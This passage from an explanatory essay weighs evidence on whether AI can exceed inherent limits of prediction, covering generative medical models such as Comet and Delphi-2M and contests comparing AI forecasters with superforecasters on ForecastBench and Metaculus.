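These models are generative but not general-purpose. Comet was trained only on medical codes and cannot write a letter or discuss a case. It supports a limited form of the absorption claim's first step, that one generative model can do many medical prediction tasks without being built for each. It doesn't show that a chatbot can do them. The evidence for the second step, that the new models beat the old tools, is fairly good for readmission and length of stay and mixed for new disease. The contrast with the Fragile Families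 Challenge may come partly from the amount of data, since Comet was trained on data from tens of thousands of times as many people.

Epic's sepsis tool also appeared to succeed on stored records. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on patients from the same health systems whom they had held back from training and whose outcomes were already known. When Comet flagged a disease weeks before the diagnosis, they could not tell whether it had detected something doctors had missed or had picked up on tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease. The sepsis tool made a similar mistake with antibiotics. Nagarathnam and colleagues list prospective evaluation, meaning tests on patients as they come in, as work still to be done.

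Accuracy can also fall when a model moves to new hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a non-generative model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Across 115 outside hospitals, an earlier version had a median AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.817 for boosted trees. A redesigned version reached 0.824, only slightly above boosted trees.

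### Whether any of them passes the inherent limits

The clearest evidence on the third step comes from Delphi-2M, an academic model that estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on the health histories of about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running research study. Its average AUC was 0.69 on a later period of the British data and, without retraining, 0.67 on data from 1.9 million Danes. It did about as well as the scores doctors already use for heart disease and dementia.

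The researchers also had Delphi-2M simulate the health of some 63,000 people after the age of 60. The simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. For individuals, the model got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year, compared with 12–13% for predictions from age and sex alone, but its accuracy fell below 14% after twenty years. Shmatko and colleagues caution that chance plays a large part in these predictions and that each one is compatible with many different outcomes. A health service could use such a model with some confidence to plan how many hospital beds it will need, but a patient would learn only a little more from it about which illness comes next than from age and sex alone.

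Where Delphi-2M fell short, better information sometimes helped more than a better algorithm. A single blood test, HbA1c, predicted diabetes better than the model did. Similarly, in intensive care, when a patient's record lacked a standard coma score, the redesigned model had an AUC of 0.775, while an older severity score with its own neurological assessment had 0.795. This fits the account of irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, in which a model cannot recover information that nobody recorded. It also means that the limit on predictive accuracy rises as records improve.

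None of these models exceeds the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor call inherent, but some results are evidence against stating those limits too broadly. Nagarathnam and colleagues report AUCs between 0.821 and 0.942 for predicting recorded deaths, over periods from three days in hospice to a year after an outpatient visit. Kapoor's remark that predictive tools cannot work, whatever the model or data, is therefore too strong for medicine. But people close to death usually show signs of it already, while a defendant's file contains no comparable sign of an arrest two years away. All of these studies concern health, so they offer only indirect evidence about bail or hiring, where records often contain less information and people have more reason to change their behaviour once they know which factors a model uses.

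Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a language model for healthcare could also take over prediction by calling on a model like Delphi-2M whenever it needed a reliable number, much as chatbots now run web searches. The doctor would use a single general-purpose system, but a specialised predictor would still produce the risk estimate, with the same limits as before.

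## Whether AI can forecast world events better than people

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the idea of irreducible error to event forecasting, which estimates the probabilities of public events such as elections and wars. In their 2025 essay they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think people already forecast such events about as accurately as the randomness of events allows. The AI Futures Project disputes this, and several contests now compare AI systems with expert forecasters.

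### What a forecasting score can show

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, in the sense that nobody could improve on that figure with the information available. Write *p* for this probability, *f* for the forecast and *Y* for the outcome (1 or 0). The expected Brier score is

$$E\big[(f-Y)^2\big]=p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and expects a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, while someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22. Better forecasting can remove only the extra 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect predict that this avoidable part of the score is already small for good human teams.

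Gaps this small are hard to detect. The forecaster who says 0.6 gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions like this one. Nobody can observe the true probability of a particular election result, so a contest can show which forecaster is more accurate but not how much room for improvement remains.

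The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a tested record of unusual accuracy, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The superforecasters' error might come almost entirely from the unpredictability of events, or it might include a good deal of human error.

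### The dispute over the ceiling

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argues that people would have considered professional pundits the best possible forecasters in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020, but better people or methods were found each time. The group adds that evolution did not select humans for forecasting accuracy. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room for improvement.

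This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who declares a limit to forecasting accuracy, but a weaker reason to expect large gains, because forecasters could keep setting records by smaller and smaller margins.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that they count tools as part of human ability and never meant a biological limit. They also said that the irreducible error changes as data improve, for instance when polling gets better. They claim that forecasting is unlike chess, where a computer's speed gives it a decisive advantage. They consider the computation in forecasting fairly simple, so they think a trained team with modest tools can extract almost all the useful information in the data.

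However, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that people often use judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board. More computation may therefore help by letting an AI gather more evidence, even if it doesn't help the AI much in reasoning about that evidence.

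It is also unclear what result would refute Narayanan and Kapoor if the human team may use AI too. The team could always submit the AI's forecast unchanged, so it would lose only if its changes made the forecast worse. The original prediction is easier to test because it mentions only simple tools, and a system that reads hundreds of web pages is not a simple tool. If an AI clearly beat a trained team using spreadsheets and polling averages, the prediction would be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that AI raises human ability, provided people using the AI beat the AI working alone.

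The 2026 contests don't distinguish between these cases. De Neufville reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, so the people in recent contests may have had more than simple tools.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about published data series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

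In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and obtained p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence of a real difference. Higher values don't prove equality, and the institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from January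 2026 to November 2027, so it came a little earlier than the institute had expected.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since resolved. Warren Hatch writes in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the result.

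ForecastBench's scoring is meant to correct for the difference in questions. On market questions, it compares each forecaster's Brier score with the score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters were better by 0.0173. Cassi's system was better than the market by 0.0220 on a later set of questions that didn't overlap with theirs. Its lead over the superforecasters on market questions is therefore less than 0.005.

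In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and did little updating of their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams, so an AI that matched the median of people working alone would not refute it. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline, but Good Judgment worries that it will use the same design.

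### Copying the market

A prediction market's price is itself a forecast, since it combines the opinions of everyone who has bet. ForecastBench gives many systems this price before they forecast, and a system that repeated it would score well without any forecasting skill. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than always answering 50%.

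The objection is much weaker against Cassi's system, which scored 76.6 to the superforecasters' 75.6. Copying market prices would have scored almost six points lower. Others had singled out these two entries before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and each beats the market price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Cassi may still start from market prices, as the superforecasters did, but it seems to add something to them.

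A month before the parity announcement, Vaticinus Research (2026) reported in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that leading models added almost no information to the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds. Larger models did not add more, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. This is evidence about the models themselves, and specially built systems such as Cassi's may do better.

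Good Judgment's other evidence is a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a probability of 100% while the market's probability stayed in the low 90s. But the Brier score for a correct forecast of 93% is only 0.005 worse than for a correct forecast of 100%, so this one success is slight evidence that superforecasters notice things that market prices don't reflect.

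### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, compete as a team against a team of the ten best bots, which are chosen by their results on other questions. The Pros can discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. This is closer to the contest Narayanan and Kapoor described.

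The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the Pros'. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −1.25 means that they gave it 49.4%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average for each season:

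| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros won every season, but their last two wins were not statistically significant. For spring, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 questions, so either team could have been the better one. Good Judgment had written in July that Metaculus's Pros were winning "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then.

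The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. A bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are included. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, its score fell to −12.08.

A separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, is open to people and bots. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first victory by an AI. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins, and de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

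The contests show that the best AI systems went from clearly worse than expert forecasters to about as good in about a year. They don't show AI meaningfully ahead, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But AI would also have to match the experts before it could far outperform them, and the change between spring and summer was too small to tell whether the bots are levelling off.

### How much room is left

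Scott Alexander, an *AI 2027* author who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats AI forecasting as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, he says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He thinks that if AI stops improving at forecasting once it matches the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If AI far surpasses people at forecasting, he would expect it to do the same in other skills. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

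In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander gives AI about a 70% chance of becoming far better at forecasting than top humans. He also estimates how it might score on a scale where an average person gets 0, Metaculus's Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple statistical models, it would score 56. If its lead matches that of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, it would score 65. If its lead matches that of chess computers over human champions, it would score 85.

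To show what these scores mean, he imagines an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. The three hypothetical AIs would give it average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. For a calibrated forecaster, this means lowering the expected Brier score on questions the market puts at 50% from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The smallest of these gains, 0.02, equals the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in 2025, so it would probably count as meaningful, though it is far from perfect prediction.

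Alexander calls some of the arithmetic guesswork. The estimate also assumes that AI's lead will resemble some earlier lead, which is the point in dispute.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves predicts that AI will become slightly better than people at forecasting but not significantly better, at least in the next couple of years. He compares most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather. As evidence, he cites *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he co-wrote that compared prediction markets with polls and simple models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than that of the simple models for sports, and 6% smaller for films. In football games between a winning team and a losing one, the market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used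 only the teams' records and which team was playing at home.

Alexander answers that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always guessing 50%, while the Pros' score on Metaculus questions was 0.13 better. This shows that world events are more predictable than football games, but not that AI could forecast them much better than the Pros, who may have come closer to the limit of predictability because the questions were easier.

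Reeves disagrees with Alexander even more about what a low ceiling would mean. He compares a low ceiling to AI failing to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. Such a failure would not show that AI was unimpressive. Reeves expects AI to far surpass people at most things and regards chess, mathematics and programming as early signs of this. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about forecasting and still be wrong about AI in general. To support their broader view, they would need evidence that people are also near the limit at other tasks.

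Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which Reeves considers a fairer test. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, although giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

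### From world events to individuals

Cassi's system and most of the leading Metaculus bots use general-purpose models, so these models can forecast events about as well as experts when given the right search and aggregation tools. This ability may not extend to predicting who will reoffend, because much of the models' advantage comes from reading quickly, and a defendant's file may contain very little to read. ForecastBench's baseline models were also barely better than a constant forecast of 50% on market questions when they weren't given the market price, and there is no betting market on whether a particular defendant will be arrested again.

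The scores are not comparable either. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider their outcomes nearly certain. A forecaster can get a very low Brier score on such questions, but not on defendants with identical files but different outcomes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest time horizons, whereas a bail tool may have to predict two years ahead.

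Outcomes for individuals can also be easier to predict than world events. A model can learn from court records of thousands of earlier defendants, but each election happens once, with its own candidates and circumstances. Even if AI never surpassed people at forecasting elections, it might still improve at predicting hospital readmissions, where generative models trained on data from millions of patients have already beaten older tools.

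Alexander imagines general-purpose models making predictions about individuals. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to marry their partner, give it the couple's messages and emails, and be told that the couple had an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. The chatbot would have far more information about the couple than a court usually has about a defendant, but Alexander offers no evidence that its forecast would be accurate. This also wouldn't be predictive AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because the person asking would be making their own decision.
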